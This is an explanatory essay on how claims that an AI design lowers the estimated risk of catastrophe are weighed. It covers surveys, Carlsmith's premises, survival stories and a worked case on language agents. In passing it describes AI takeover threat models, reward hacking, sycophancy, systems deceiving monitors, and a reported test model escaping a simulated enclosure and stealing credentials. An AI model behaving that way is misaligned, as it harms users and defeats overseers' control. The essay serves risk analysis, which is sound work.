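# Can a change in AI architecture lower the estimated risk of catastrophe? How such claims are assessed

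## What p(doom) measures and what counts as architecture

P(doom) is a person's probability that advanced artificial intelligence will cause human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. The term began as a dark in-joke on internet forums and reached a wider public in 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4 and several well-known researchers began to warn about where the technology was heading. Some researchers hold that choosing one AI design over another would make a catastrophe much less likely. Judging such a claim requires defining both terms, because people use "p(doom)" for quite different events, and "architecture" can mean the structure of a neural network or the whole software system around it.

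Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter from the French Center for AI Safety, define p(doom) as a subjective probability and note that no standard method exists for calculating it. Insurers can estimate the chance of a house fire from past fires, but there are no past encounters with superhuman AI to count. A p(doom) therefore records how strongly someone expects disaster after weighing theoretical arguments, experiments on present systems and guesses about how companies and governments will behave. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, puts his own figure at 10–20%, but he told CNN that anyone who offers such a number is "really just making a wild guess" (quoted in Axios, *Here's how AI could kill us all*). Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*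 (AI as Normal Technology) that governments should not rely on these figures.

### What an estimate depends on

Two people who both say 10% may disagree completely, because one means that everyone dies and the other includes futures in which people survive but never regain control of their affairs. Estimates are much higher when they include less severe outcomes. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) cites a study of 89 superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of prediction) and other experts that put the chance of AI killing at least a tenth of the population by the end of the century at 2.1%, and the chance of it causing extinction at 0.38%. The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counted an outcome such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as catastrophic, and put 18 of 24 risks above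 10% within five years if business went on as usual. Humanity would recover from most disasters of that size, so these are not p(doom) figures in the ordinary sense.

Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment research at OpenAI, has given different probabilities for different outcomes, so a single p(doom) figure does not capture his view. Grey and Segerie list him at 46%. In 2023 Christiano gave roughly that probability to the broadest outcome he considered, that humanity will have irreversibly spoiled its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He gave about 20% to an AI takeover. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that he recently warned of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control, which is also different from extinction.

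Most estimates also add together disasters with different causes. People might deliberately misuse AI, for example to make a biological weapon, or they might lose control of a system that pursues something its makers never intended. The second kind is called a misalignment catastrophe, because *alignment* is the work of making AI systems behave as people intend. Proposals for safer architectures mostly address loss of control. If someone's 10% estimate consists of six percentage points for loss of control and four for misuse, a design that eliminated the first risk would still leave that person at 4%.

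A longer time limit can raise the probability of an event but never lower it, since whatever happens by 2030 has also happened by 2050. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, reports that a set of AI forecasting programs gave a probability of under 0.5% that AI kills about a billion people by 2030, and under 5% by 2050. Many questions set no time limit. In 2023, for example, AI Impacts, which has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, asked for the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the mean answer was 16.2% and the median 5%. Grey and Segerie give a mean of 14.4% for the version of the question with a 100-year limit. The small gap between the means suggests that respondents who saw no deadline were mostly thinking about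 this century.

Estimates also differ in whether they take the arrival of advanced AI for granted. Christiano expects humanity to lose control permanently *if* someone builds superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best human minds, without better alignment than exists today. That is a conditional probability, which doesn't include how likely the condition is. Suppose a forecaster gives superintelligence a 50% chance of arriving by 2050, and catastrophe a 20% chance if it does. If the danger without superintelligence is negligible, the unconditional probability of catastrophe is half of 20%, or 10%. (Joe Carlsmith's estimate multiplies the probabilities of a longer chain of premises in the same way.) The condition can change a forecast a great deal. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts gave roughly a 25% chance that two more large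 democracies turn authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. Without that condition, the median forecast was that the number of authoritarian states among the largest economies would stay about the same.

Estimates of how likely the condition is depend on its wording. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that researchers in the latest AI Impacts survey gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date for a 50% chance moved to 2098, and the survey team could not fully explain the difference.

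### The spread of estimates in 2026

These estimates drew wider public attention in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly backed him. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reports that Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans at more than 10% "within the next decade" and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* notes that this was his personal view, not a company figure. His estimate concerns systems that do not exist yet, and he later said that the risk from models available today is low.

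Hubinger specified both an outcome, extinction, and a time limit, about 2036. Press reports shortened the limit. The Irish Times reported a chance of extinction by 2030, and the summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) has "this decade". Anyone who believed the shorter limit would have thought Hubinger considerably more alarmed than he had said he was.

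Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views, and much of the argument that followed was about what a figure like 10% means. People inside a laboratory may use it to express enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, while most other people hear it as a safety officer announcing that one flight in ten will crash. Some thought the figure was too low. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told Scripps News in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that he considers everyone on the planet dying the most likely outcome. In the same report, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objected that a scientific claim has to be open to disproof. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* quotes a post by Marcus, a long-standing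 critic of the industry, who took a position between them. He wrote that Coxon was exaggerating what AI would do soon but had given a plausible account of the two companies.

Individual estimates of p(doom) range from near zero to near certainty. Axios reports that Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, puts it at 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs, calls doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* covers interviews with twelve current and former staff of the large laboratories. One of them, Geoffrey Irving, compares humanity's chances to a coin toss. Another, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, says the risk is at least 10%, a figure he himself considers absurdly high. The interviewers acknowledge that their sample is not representative.

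Surveys cover more people, but their results depend heavily on who answers. AI Impacts collected its latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. About a tenth of the researchers it contacted replied, and staff of the leading companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less. The median answer to the question about extinction or permanent disempowerment was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and Portfolio gives the mean as 18.3%. The mean is well above the median because some answers were very high. A quarter of respondents said 1% or less and another quarter said 25% or more, according to Hanania in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* Among people who chose to attend a Harvard event on the subject, the median answer to a reworded version of the question was near 50%.

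Specifying the outcome and deadline removes only part of the disagreement. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of extinction or a comparable permanent loss of control by 2050. According to Omni's summary, *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors in Gothenburg put the risk at 60–80%, others called it low, and another group thought too little was known to give any figure.

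### Architecture: the network and the system around it

Most of today's leading AI systems are built around a *language model*, a neural network that developers train on a large amount of text to predict what comes next. A neural network is a very large set of adjustable numbers arranged in layers of arithmetic. Architecture is how an AI system is put together, and it has two levels.

At the level of the network, architecture means the operations the layers perform and how the layers connect, both of which engineers fix before training begins. A transformer, the usual example, produces each new word or fragment of a word by passing the text so far through a fixed stack of layers, each of which draws in information from earlier parts of the text. A chain of reasoning with too many steps for one pass through the stack must therefore rely on words the model has already written. A different network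 could pass its internal numbers through the same layers many times before writing anything, which would allow long reasoning that never appears as text.

At the system level, architecture covers everything that engineers connect to the network, such as memory, software tools, checking programs and other models. The standard example is the *language agent*. An *agent* is a system that pursues a task over many steps and acts on its surroundings; Eastern Eye's *Why are companies unable to do anything* contrasts an AI that only answers questions with one that browses the internet, runs code and works with little supervision. A language agent does this by calling a language model repeatedly. A program sends the model a goal and some notes as text, the model returns a next step, and the program carries out that step, adds the result to the notes and calls the model again. Adding a second model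 that must approve each step before the program carries it out would change the system's architecture without changing the network.

The line between architecture and training is much less clear than this suggests. Developers usually follow the text-prediction stage with *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts tasks, a scoring rule rewards some attempts, and the training procedure adjusts the network to make rewarded behaviour more common. Two copies of a transformer can have the same architecture but behave very differently after different reinforcement learning. Financial Express describes an experiment in which a model had trained in an environment where it could exploit flaws in the scoring. During later security tests, it broke out of a simulated enclosure and stole credentials, which nobody could have predicted from a diagram of the network.

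Architecture in turn limits what training can do. For example, developers can't reward a model for sound written reasoning if it reasons in hidden numbers. Developers also run reinforcement learning inside the agent software the model will later run in, so the network adapts to that software's tools and memory, and the two levels of architecture are no longer independent. Some proposals that sound like architectures also depend heavily on a training method. Yoshua Bengio's proposed Scientist AI would explain and predict the world without goals of its own, but its lack of goals would depend at least as much on how it is trained as on how its parts are connected. A claim that an architecture is safe is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the training method.

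### Three claims that share one phrase

Someone who says that language agents "lower p(doom)" could mean any of three things.

The claim may be that catastrophe is less likely if advanced AI takes the form of language agents than if it is, say, a single network trained end to end to pursue goals. The supposed reason is that people can read an agent's plans and stop the bad ones. This claim compares two conditional risks, so it can be true even if nobody ever builds an advanced language agent.

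The claim may instead be that the world is in less danger because the design exists. That can be true only if developers use language agents in their most capable systems, in place of something more dangerous. If every company was going to build them anyway, recommending them changes nothing. The world could even become more dangerous while each system became safer, for instance if agents made of cheap, ready-made parts caused advanced AI to arrive several years sooner or made it available to more people who would misuse it.

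The remaining possibility is that the speaker has learned something. A forecaster who expected end-to-end networks, and who already thought language agents safer, may lower her estimate after reading that the leading companies have settled on language agents. Her p(doom) falls because she has better information, even though the companies' plans are the same as before she read about them. It might rise again if an experiment shows that the agents' written plans are a poor guide to what they do. The doubling of the median in the AI Impacts survey is also a change of this sort. It shows that the researchers who answered had become more worried, which is some evidence about the danger but not a measurement of it.

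### Points, ratios and odds

People also describe the size of a reduction in several ways. A fall from 10% to 5% is a reduction of five percentage points, or a relative reduction of 50%. In odds, the ratio of the chance that something happens to the chance that it does not, it is a fall from 1:9 to 1:19.

When a small probability falls, the odds fall by nearly the same factor. A fall from 10% to 5%, for example, halves the probability and divides the odds by 2.1. A fall from 90% to 45% also halves the probability, but it removes 45 percentage points and divides the odds by 11, from 9:1 to 9:11. A design that "halves the risk" would take half a point off an estimate of 1% and 12.5 points off an estimate of 25%, the lower and upper quartiles of the AI Impacts survey.

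## Turning a claim about a design into a change in probability

A design can lower someone's p(doom) only by reducing some part of the risk, so the calculation has to start from an estimate broken into parts. Later steps adjust for how many developers would use the design, how much safety the estimate already includes, and the chance that the case for the design is wrong.

### Carlsmith's six premises

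*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) divides one route to catastrophe into six premises, all of which would have to come true by 2070. The premises concern what Carlsmith calls APS systems, which outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans to pursue objectives, using a model of the world accurate enough to show what gaining power over people would achieve. Power helps with almost any objective, so an APS system with a faulty objective might try to gain power and resist anyone who tried to stop it.

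| Premise | Probability if the earlier premises are true | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
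| 5. This grows into the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the product to 5%. In May 2022 he raised his total to more than 10%, but he left the six figures in the report unchanged. He asks readers not to put much weight on any of them. Low and high values for the premises give totals of about 1% and 40%, and his own central estimate varies between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he has in mind. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, estimated the premises without looking at Carlsmith's numbers and got a total of 3%, which he later thought should be nearer 4%. He wrote in the Alignment Newsletter that the gap between his total and Carlsmith's was tiny compared with the overall uncertainty.

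Different designs would affect the probability of different premises. If collections of narrow, specialised programs could do everything people wanted, there would be little reason to build APS systems, and premise 2 would be less likely. A design whose objectives were easier to control would make premise 3 less likely. Readable plans might help people catch a dangerous system before it did serious damage (premise 4) or stop it afterwards (premise 5). Halving the probability of premise 3 alone would lower the total from 5.1% to 2.6%. Halving the probabilities of premises 3, 4 and 5 would lower it to 0.6%, an eightfold reduction. A claim of a very large reduction can therefore rest on several claims of modest ones, each of which needs its own evidence. The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini use Carlsmith's numbers to argue that language agents cut the risk tenfold.

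Changing the probability of one premise and leaving the rest alone can overstate a design's benefit, because the design may solve only the easy cases. Suppose that half of the futures in which the first four premises are true are mild, with a 20% chance that the damage grows into permanent disempowerment, and the other half are severe, with a 60% chance. The average is 40%, which is Carlsmith's estimate for premise 5. A design that prevented every mild case would halve the chance that the first four premises are all true, but it would raise the probability of premise 5 to 60%, because only severe cases would be left. The total probability of catastrophe would then be 3.9%, compared with 2.6% if premise 5 were mistakenly left at 40%.

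### Survival stories

*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, describes four ways humanity might survive. Scientific barriers might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful (a technical plateau), or humanity might ban the research (a cultural plateau). If extremely powerful systems do appear, their goals might keep them from destroying humanity (alignment), or people might reliably detect and disable the systems whose goals do not (oversight). Catastrophe happens only if all four fail. Its probability is the product of the four probabilities of failure, each conditional on the earlier failures.

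If each story has a 50% chance of success, the probability of catastrophe is 6.25%. A pessimist who gives each story 10% gets 66%, and an optimist who gives each 90% gets 0.01%. (The caption to the paper's table mistakenly multiplies the chances of success, but the figures in the table are right.) Cappelen and colleagues think the optimist's numbers are unreasonable and argue that the risk is at least 5%. Even if the two plateaus have a combined 80% chance, alignment or oversight must save humanity in more than three quarters of the remaining futures to keep the risk below 5%.

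Their figures are not directly comparable with Carlsmith's, because they cover a few thousand years and include deliberate misuse of AI. His estimate runs only to 2070 and includes only systems that seek power against their makers' intentions.

In this scheme, a safer architecture would usually improve alignment or oversight. How much it helps depends on the chance of failure that remains. Raising the chance that oversight works from 90% to 99% cuts the total risk by nine tenths, but the same nine-point gain from 10% to 19% cuts it by only a tenth. The chance that oversight works also has to be estimated for cases where alignment has already failed. A system that deceived its developers about its goals may be good at deceiving monitors too, so oversight is probably less reliable in those cases than tests on well-behaved systems would suggest.

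A design that makes one story more likely can make another less likely. Cappelen and colleagues imagine an AI system in 2030 that could destroy a small city. Safety technology stops it, nobody is alarmed enough to ban further research, and in 2040 a more powerful system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. They do not conclude that anyone should allow accidents, and they admit that the size of the effect is hard to estimate. But someone whose risk estimate relies heavily on a future ban should subtract something from the benefit of any design that prevents the accidents most likely to lead to that ban.

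### Does multiplying premises bias the answer?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that people who multiply the probabilities of many stages together usually get an answer that is too low. He calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. Jeff Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (jefftk, 2016) quotes the objection and replies to it.

Yudkowsky's main complaint is that people estimate the later stages without really imagining that the earlier ones have happened. The statistician Nate Silver once split Donald Trump's route to the 2016 Republican nomination into six stages. Yudkowsky suspects that Silver judged the later stages by what he already believed about Trump, when he should have asked what he would believe after watching Trump win the early ones. People also overlook other routes to the same outcome, and they avoid probabilities close to 0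 or 1. The last habit alone can cause a large error, because someone who gives 70% to each of six premises that deserve 90% gets a combined probability of 12% instead of 53%.

Multiplying the probabilities is still valid if each one is conditional on the stages before it. Yudkowsky had also criticized Kaufman's estimate of the chances that cryonics, freezing dead people in the hope of reviving them, would work. Kaufman replied that he had used conditional probabilities throughout. He conceded that it is very hard to absorb a surprising hypothetical as fully as a real event, which makes such predictions less trustworthy. He still defended the method because businesses use it to predict how many people will complete every step of a process such as a purchase, and it works much better there than guessing the total. The comparison with AI risk is loose because a business can check each step against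 its records, and no such records exist for AI takeovers.

Carlsmith anticipated the objection, and he points out that a forecast made in one step can hide how many separate things would have to happen. As a check, he rewrote his argument with three premises, to which he gave probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again as a list of reasons why things might turn out well. Both versions produced about the same estimate as the original. He gives this check only limited weight because he was already used to thinking in terms of his six premises.

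A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage*, describes the opposite bias, in which a long list of alternative routes to an outcome can make it look too probable. Omissions also distort estimates. As Carlsmith acknowledges, his estimate is too low if some routes to disaster avoid one of his premises. The estimate from survival stories is too high if Cappelen and colleagues left out any ways of surviving, and a fifth story with a 50% chance of success would halve it.

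Some of these errors do not affect a comparison between two designs. If Carlsmith's first premise should be 90% instead of 65%, a design that halves the probability of premise 3 still halves the product of the six. Leaving out routes to catastrophe is a more serious error because it does not cancel out in the comparison. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that do not fit all his premises, such as power-seeking by systems that fall short of his definition of APS. If the true figures were 5% through the six premises and 2% by other routes, a design that reduced the first tenfold and left the second unchanged would lower the total from 7% to 2.5%, less than a threefold reduction.

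### Weighting by adoption

So far the calculation assumes that everyone uses the safer design. The adoption share of a design is the probability that developers use it in the most capable systems. If one design or another will be decisive, the total risk is the sum, over all the designs, of adoption share multiplied by conditional risk:

total risk = (share of design 1 × risk of design 1) + (share of design 2 × risk of design 2) + …

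Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10% if developers use the conventional design and 2% if they use a safer one, which currently has a 10% share of adoption. The total risk is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 2%, or 9.2%. A proposal that raises the safer design's share to 30% lowers the total to 7.6%. The total falls by only 1.6 percentage points, although the two designs differ by 8. With only two designs, the fall equals the change in share (20 points) multiplied by the difference in risk (8 points).

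The shortcut assumes that the developers who switch are typical, but careful developers are more likely to accept an alignment tax, which is the capability, money or time given up by choosing the safer design. Their conventional systems might have been less dangerous than average. If the switchers would otherwise have built systems with a 5% risk, the total falls by only 0.6 points. For the same reason, a comparison between existing products that use a design and products that do not may partly measure how cautious their makers are.

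These figures are also conditional on the arrival of advanced AI, and a new design can change how likely that is. Carlsmith gives his first premise a probability of 65%. If the safer design were also cheap and easy to build, and this raised the probability to 80%, the design's whole benefit would be lost, because the unconditional risk would go from 6.0% before the proposal (65% of 9.2%) to 6.1% after it (80% of 7.6%).

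### Several developers, when one failure is enough

The adoption formula is suitable if one kind of system ends up dominating. Growiec and Prettner (2026) consider this likely in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They argue that even if several developers build transformative AI at once, small differences in ability would grow as each system acquired more computing power and improved itself, until perhaps one was in charge. If no system dominates, avoiding catastrophe requires that none of them cause one.

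If ten developers each have a system with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the failures are independent, the chance that none of them fails is 0.99¹⁰, or 90.4%, so the total risk is 9.6%. If eight of the developers adopt a design with a 0.1% risk, the total falls to 2.8%. This is a reduction of about 3.5 times, even though the risk from each of those eight systems fell tenfold.

Most of the remaining risk comes from the two developers who did not change. Even if the new design were perfect, the total would still be 2.0%. Persuading a ninth developer to adopt the imperfect version would lower it to 1.9%. Once most developers have switched, making the design cheaper or easier to copy can therefore reduce risk more than making it safer. The same arithmetic applies to systems that come one after another. Cappelen and colleagues are pessimistic about oversight partly because small risks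 build up over many systems and many years unless they are perfectly correlated.

Correlation changes these results a great deal. Failures are correlated if they tend to happen together, for example because all the developers use the same training method and it has the same hidden flaw everywhere. In the extreme case, either all ten conventional systems fail or none does, and the total risk is 1% instead of 9.6%. If eight developers then switch to the safer design, and their systems can fail only when the conventional ones would too, partial adoption doesn't reduce the total risk, because the two remaining conventional systems are as dangerous as ten. Real failures are presumably somewhere between independent and fully correlated, and an estimate for several developers is incomplete without an assumption about how correlated they are.

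Correlation looks helpful in this example only because a single failure is enough for disaster. Carlsmith also considers people using well-behaved AI systems to defend against badly behaved ones. If such defences work, catastrophe might require most systems to fail at once. In that case, a world where every developer uses the same design would be more dangerous than one with varied designs.

### Counting the same safety twice

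Many estimates of p(doom) already include some chance that developers will find and use safer designs. Carlsmith, for example, explicitly gives a 20% chance that premise 2 is false, mainly because collections of specialised systems, or networks that do not plan in the relevant sense, might do the work just as well.

Suppose someone proposes a modular design and persuades us that the chance of this happening is really 40%. The new total comes from changing premise 2 from 80% to 60% and multiplying again, which gives 3.9%. Taking 40% off Carlsmith's total would give 3.1%, which is too low because he has already taken off 20%. The same mistake is possible in the adoption example. A forecaster whose total is 9.2%, and who hears that the new design is five times safer, cannot divide her total by five, because it already includes a 10% chance that developers use the design and a 90% chance that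 they do not.

In a footnote, Cappelen and colleagues suggest choosing between safety strategies using the probability of doom conditional on each one, because an unconditional estimate depends on assumptions about what people will choose. The benefit of a proposal is the difference between the risk if people pursue it and the risk if they don't. If a forecaster was already certain that people would pursue it, news that they have begun should not change her p(doom), however much the work reduces the risk.

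A forecaster can also double count by adjusting her estimate for evidence that has not arrived yet. Suppose her estimate is 10% and she is waiting for an experiment on whether language agents' actions match their written plans. She thinks there is a 60% chance of a good result, which would lower her estimate to 6%. A bad result must then raise it to 16%, since 0.6 × 6% + 0.4 × 16% = 10%. Her present estimate has to equal the average of her possible future estimates, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. If she confidently expects research to lower her estimate to 5%, she has no good reason to keep it at 10% now. She can consistently expect good news to be more likely than bad, but then bad news must raise her estimate by more than good news would lower it. For the same reason, Carlsmith could not consistently have expected in 2021 to double his estimate a year later.

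### The chance that the argument is wrong

A proof or a detailed safety case may lead to a very small conditional risk, such as one in a thousand. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a figure of this kind is the probability of catastrophe *if the argument behind it is sound*. Writing X for the catastrophe and A for the soundness of the argument, the full probability is

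P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The probability of catastrophe is the sum of two terms. The first is the claimed risk multiplied by the chance that the argument for it is sound. The second is the estimated risk if the argument fails, multiplied by the chance that it fails. For example, the chance of a catastrophe given in a report might be one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the report contains a serious flaw, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it does, the probability is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

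Ord and colleagues test their method on particle colliders, which some people feared might destroy the Earth. One analysis for a collider at Brookhaven bounded the yearly risk from one kind of accident at two in a billion. The reasoning took about 30 steps. If each step had a one in ten thousand chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be 0.3%, more than a million times that bound. The safety case did contain a flaw, though it did not invalidate the case. It treated the survival of the Earth and other bodies as evidence that such collisions are harmless, but people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed and corrected this after the collider had been running for five years.

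An argument can fail in its theory, in the model that applies the theory to a particular case, or in its calculations. For a language agent, the theory might be that the system acts on the plans it writes down, and the model might be a description of how people would monitor those plans in a future product. Someone who is 95% sure of the theory, 95% sure of the model given the theory, and 95% sure of the calculations is only 86% sure of the whole argument.

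The table shows how a 10% chance of error changes the risk implied by various claims about a design, assuming the risk is 10% for conventional systems and also 10% if the claim is wrong.

| Claimed risk | Claimed reduction | Risk after allowing for error | Actual reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 times | 5.5% | 1.8 times |
| 1% | 10 times | 1.9% | 5.3 times |
| 0.1% | 100 times | 1.09% | 9.2 times |
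| 0.001% | 10,000 times | 1.0% | 10 times |

The chance of error multiplied by the fallback risk sets a floor of 1%, so no claim about the design, however strong, can lower the estimated risk by more than a factor of ten. This adjustment has little effect on a modest claim, but a claimed tenfold reduction leaves a risk of 1.9% instead of 1%. That is close to the 2% in the adoption example, where a rise in adoption from 10% to 30% lowered the total risk from 9.2% to 7.6%. A claimed tenfold reduction in a design's risk can therefore reduce the risk to the world by less than a fifth.

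The fallback is the hardest number to choose. Ord and colleagues admit that in the collider case nobody has much idea what it should be. For AI designs, a natural starting point is the risk of a conventional system, since a design whose special protection fails may be no safer than that. The risk could be somewhat lower if the protection partly works, or higher if developers who trusted the argument gave the system more power or dropped other precautions.

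An unreliable argument is sometimes as likely to overstate a danger as to understate it, and doubting it then leaves the estimate unchanged. The essay *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* gives the example of a lottery ticket. The draw may be rigged, but there is no more reason to think that someone rigged it in favour of this ticket than against it, so the odds stay the same. Ord and colleagues argue that doubt should raise an estimate of extremely low risk, because almost any alternative figure would be higher. By the same reasoning, doubt about an argument for near-certain doom ought to lower an estimate such as Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99%, while an estimate in the middle of the range changes much less.

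Better evidence can lower the floor. Ord and colleagues recommend having other people repeat the calculations and setting a team of critics against the team that made the estimate. A second, independent argument helps most. The later safety case for the Large Hadron Collider contained three arguments about black holes, each of which would still hold if the previous one failed. If two independent arguments for an AI design each have a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is 1%, and the largest possible reduction in estimated risk rises from tenfold to a hundredfold. But the arguments must be independent. An argument that relies on people reading an agent's plans is not independent of one that relies on a second model checking them, because both fail if the agent does not act on what it writes.

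## A worked case: the claim that language agents cut the risk tenfold

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2023), in *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe*, argue that the arrival of language agents should lower estimates of risk by about a factor of ten. Few people have argued from an architecture to a number. The reduction applies only to misalignment catastrophes, a limit Kirk-Giannini restated in reply to a critic who thought that well-aligned systems would be more useful to malicious people. Even if the argument were correct, someone whose 10% p(doom) consists of six percentage points for loss of control and four for misuse would therefore end up at 4.6%, not 1%.

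The claim is also conditional on artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which the two philosophers mean an agent that can make complex long-term plans for a wide range of goals and carry them out effectively. They do not estimate how likely AGI is.

### How the design works

A language agent, as Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini use the term, keeps one or more files of ordinary sentences that serve as its beliefs, desires, plans and observations. A program determines which sentences go to a language model and what happens to the model's answer.

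Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023 using OpenAI's GPT-3.5. A written backstory gives each character an occupation, relationships and goals. The program records the character's observations as sentences in a file called the memory stream. This file is too long to use all at once, so the program asks the model to score the memories for importance and pick out the ones that matter at the moment. It also asks the model for general conclusions about the character's values and relationships, and adds the answers to the file. Park and colleagues call this step reflection. Each day the program sends the model the important memories and asks for a plan, which the character follows unless events during the day change it. One character, Sam Moore, woke up with the goal of running in a local election and spent the day asking people to vote for him,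 and by evening the whole town was talking about his chances.

The language model answers separate questions, such as how important a memory is or what someone with these goals would do today, and keeps nothing from one question to the next. Sam Moore's ambition to win the election lasts all day only because the program keeps sending the same sentences back to the model. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini contrast this with Gato, a single network that learned to handle text, images and games. Gato has no file that people could read to learn its goals.

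They see nothing in principle to stop this design from reaching AGI. It would need more ways of acting on the world, a longer memory, and a language model that reasons well enough to carry out complex plans and revise them.

### Why such agents might be safer

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini begin with how people usually give an AI system a goal. In reinforcement learning, the goal is a scoring formula, and if the formula is slightly wrong, the system learns the wrong thing. This problem is called *reward misspecification*. Popov and colleagues wanted an agent to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, so they rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside. It learned to flip the red brick over instead. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, players score by hitting targets along the course, and an agent learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly, instead of finishing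 the race.

A language agent does not need a new formula for each task. Its user can write "Put the red Legos on top of the blue Legos", and a model such as GPT-4 does not count flipping a brick over as completing the task. Users can add limits in the same way, such as telling the agent not to harm people.

A system can also learn the wrong goal from a correct formula if two things always went together in training, a mistake called *goal misgeneralization*. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples in a small simulated world full of monsters, where shields gave protection. When they moved it to a world without monsters, it kept collecting shields. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to open chests in a world with many chests and few keys. In a world with few chests and many keys, the agents kept gathering keys they had no use for. The worry is that a system that cannot tell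 means from ends might also come to pursue power for its own sake.

In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, an agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When offered a choice between a red diagonal line and a yellow gem, it tended to choose the gem, because nothing in its training had shown whether colour or shape mattered. More varied training does not always help. In a similar maze, agents learned to go to the upper right corner instead of looking for the cheese, and some of the problem remained after the experimenters began putting the cheese in other places. The designer of a language agent can tell it whether colour or shape matters, or explain that keys are only for opening chests.

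The remaining reason is that people can read the agent's files. If the agent decides to seek power, the decision should appear as a sentence in its plan, where a person or a less capable AI system could find it and shut the agent down. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that the network that writes the plan is as hard to interpret as any other. They compare it to a human brain. People can't read each other's neurons, but they still predict and explain each other's actions quite well from beliefs and desires.

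This comparison sets failures observed in experiments against successes of language agents that are mostly predicted. The two philosophers infer from what GPT-4 seems to know how a language agent would act in the chest-and-key world or when given bricks to stack, but they don't report testing one in either case. The inference is plausible for these tasks, but an agent can know what an instruction means without acting on it, just as a student may understand that the teacher wants an original essay and still copy one.

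Some of their own examples of failure also come from language models. Perez and colleagues found that models trained on human approval tended to change their answers according to the user's apparent views. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained to give helpful answers to harmless questions, explained how to steal without getting caught. Stating a language agent's goals in words removes the scoring formula from the individual task, but the agent still contains a model that was shaped by such formulas in training.

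Readable files can also mislead. One early reader imagined a program that stores the opposite of every task and reverses it before acting. Anyone who opened the file would get the agent's intentions backwards. Engineers could easily correct for this if they had written the reversal into the program, because they could look it up in the code. It would be much harder if the network had come to use an ordinary phrase in an unusual way, because no code would record the new meaning.

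Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini concede that words may not cover every situation. They imagine a language agent running a mining submarine, out of contact with its owners. It finds an unknown, intelligent form of life that the mining harms, and it might keep mining. They reply that a human captain might too, and that the agent would at least leave an intelligible account of its reasons. But here they compare the agent with a person, and the tenfold claim requires a comparison with other AI designs.

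### The arithmetic

The calculation uses the last four of Carlsmith's six premises, because the first two concern whether advanced systems become possible and whether people have reasons to build them. Carlsmith's probabilities for these four multiply to 9.9%, which Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini round to 10%. (Multiplying by the 52% for the first two premises gives Carlsmith's total of 5.1%.)

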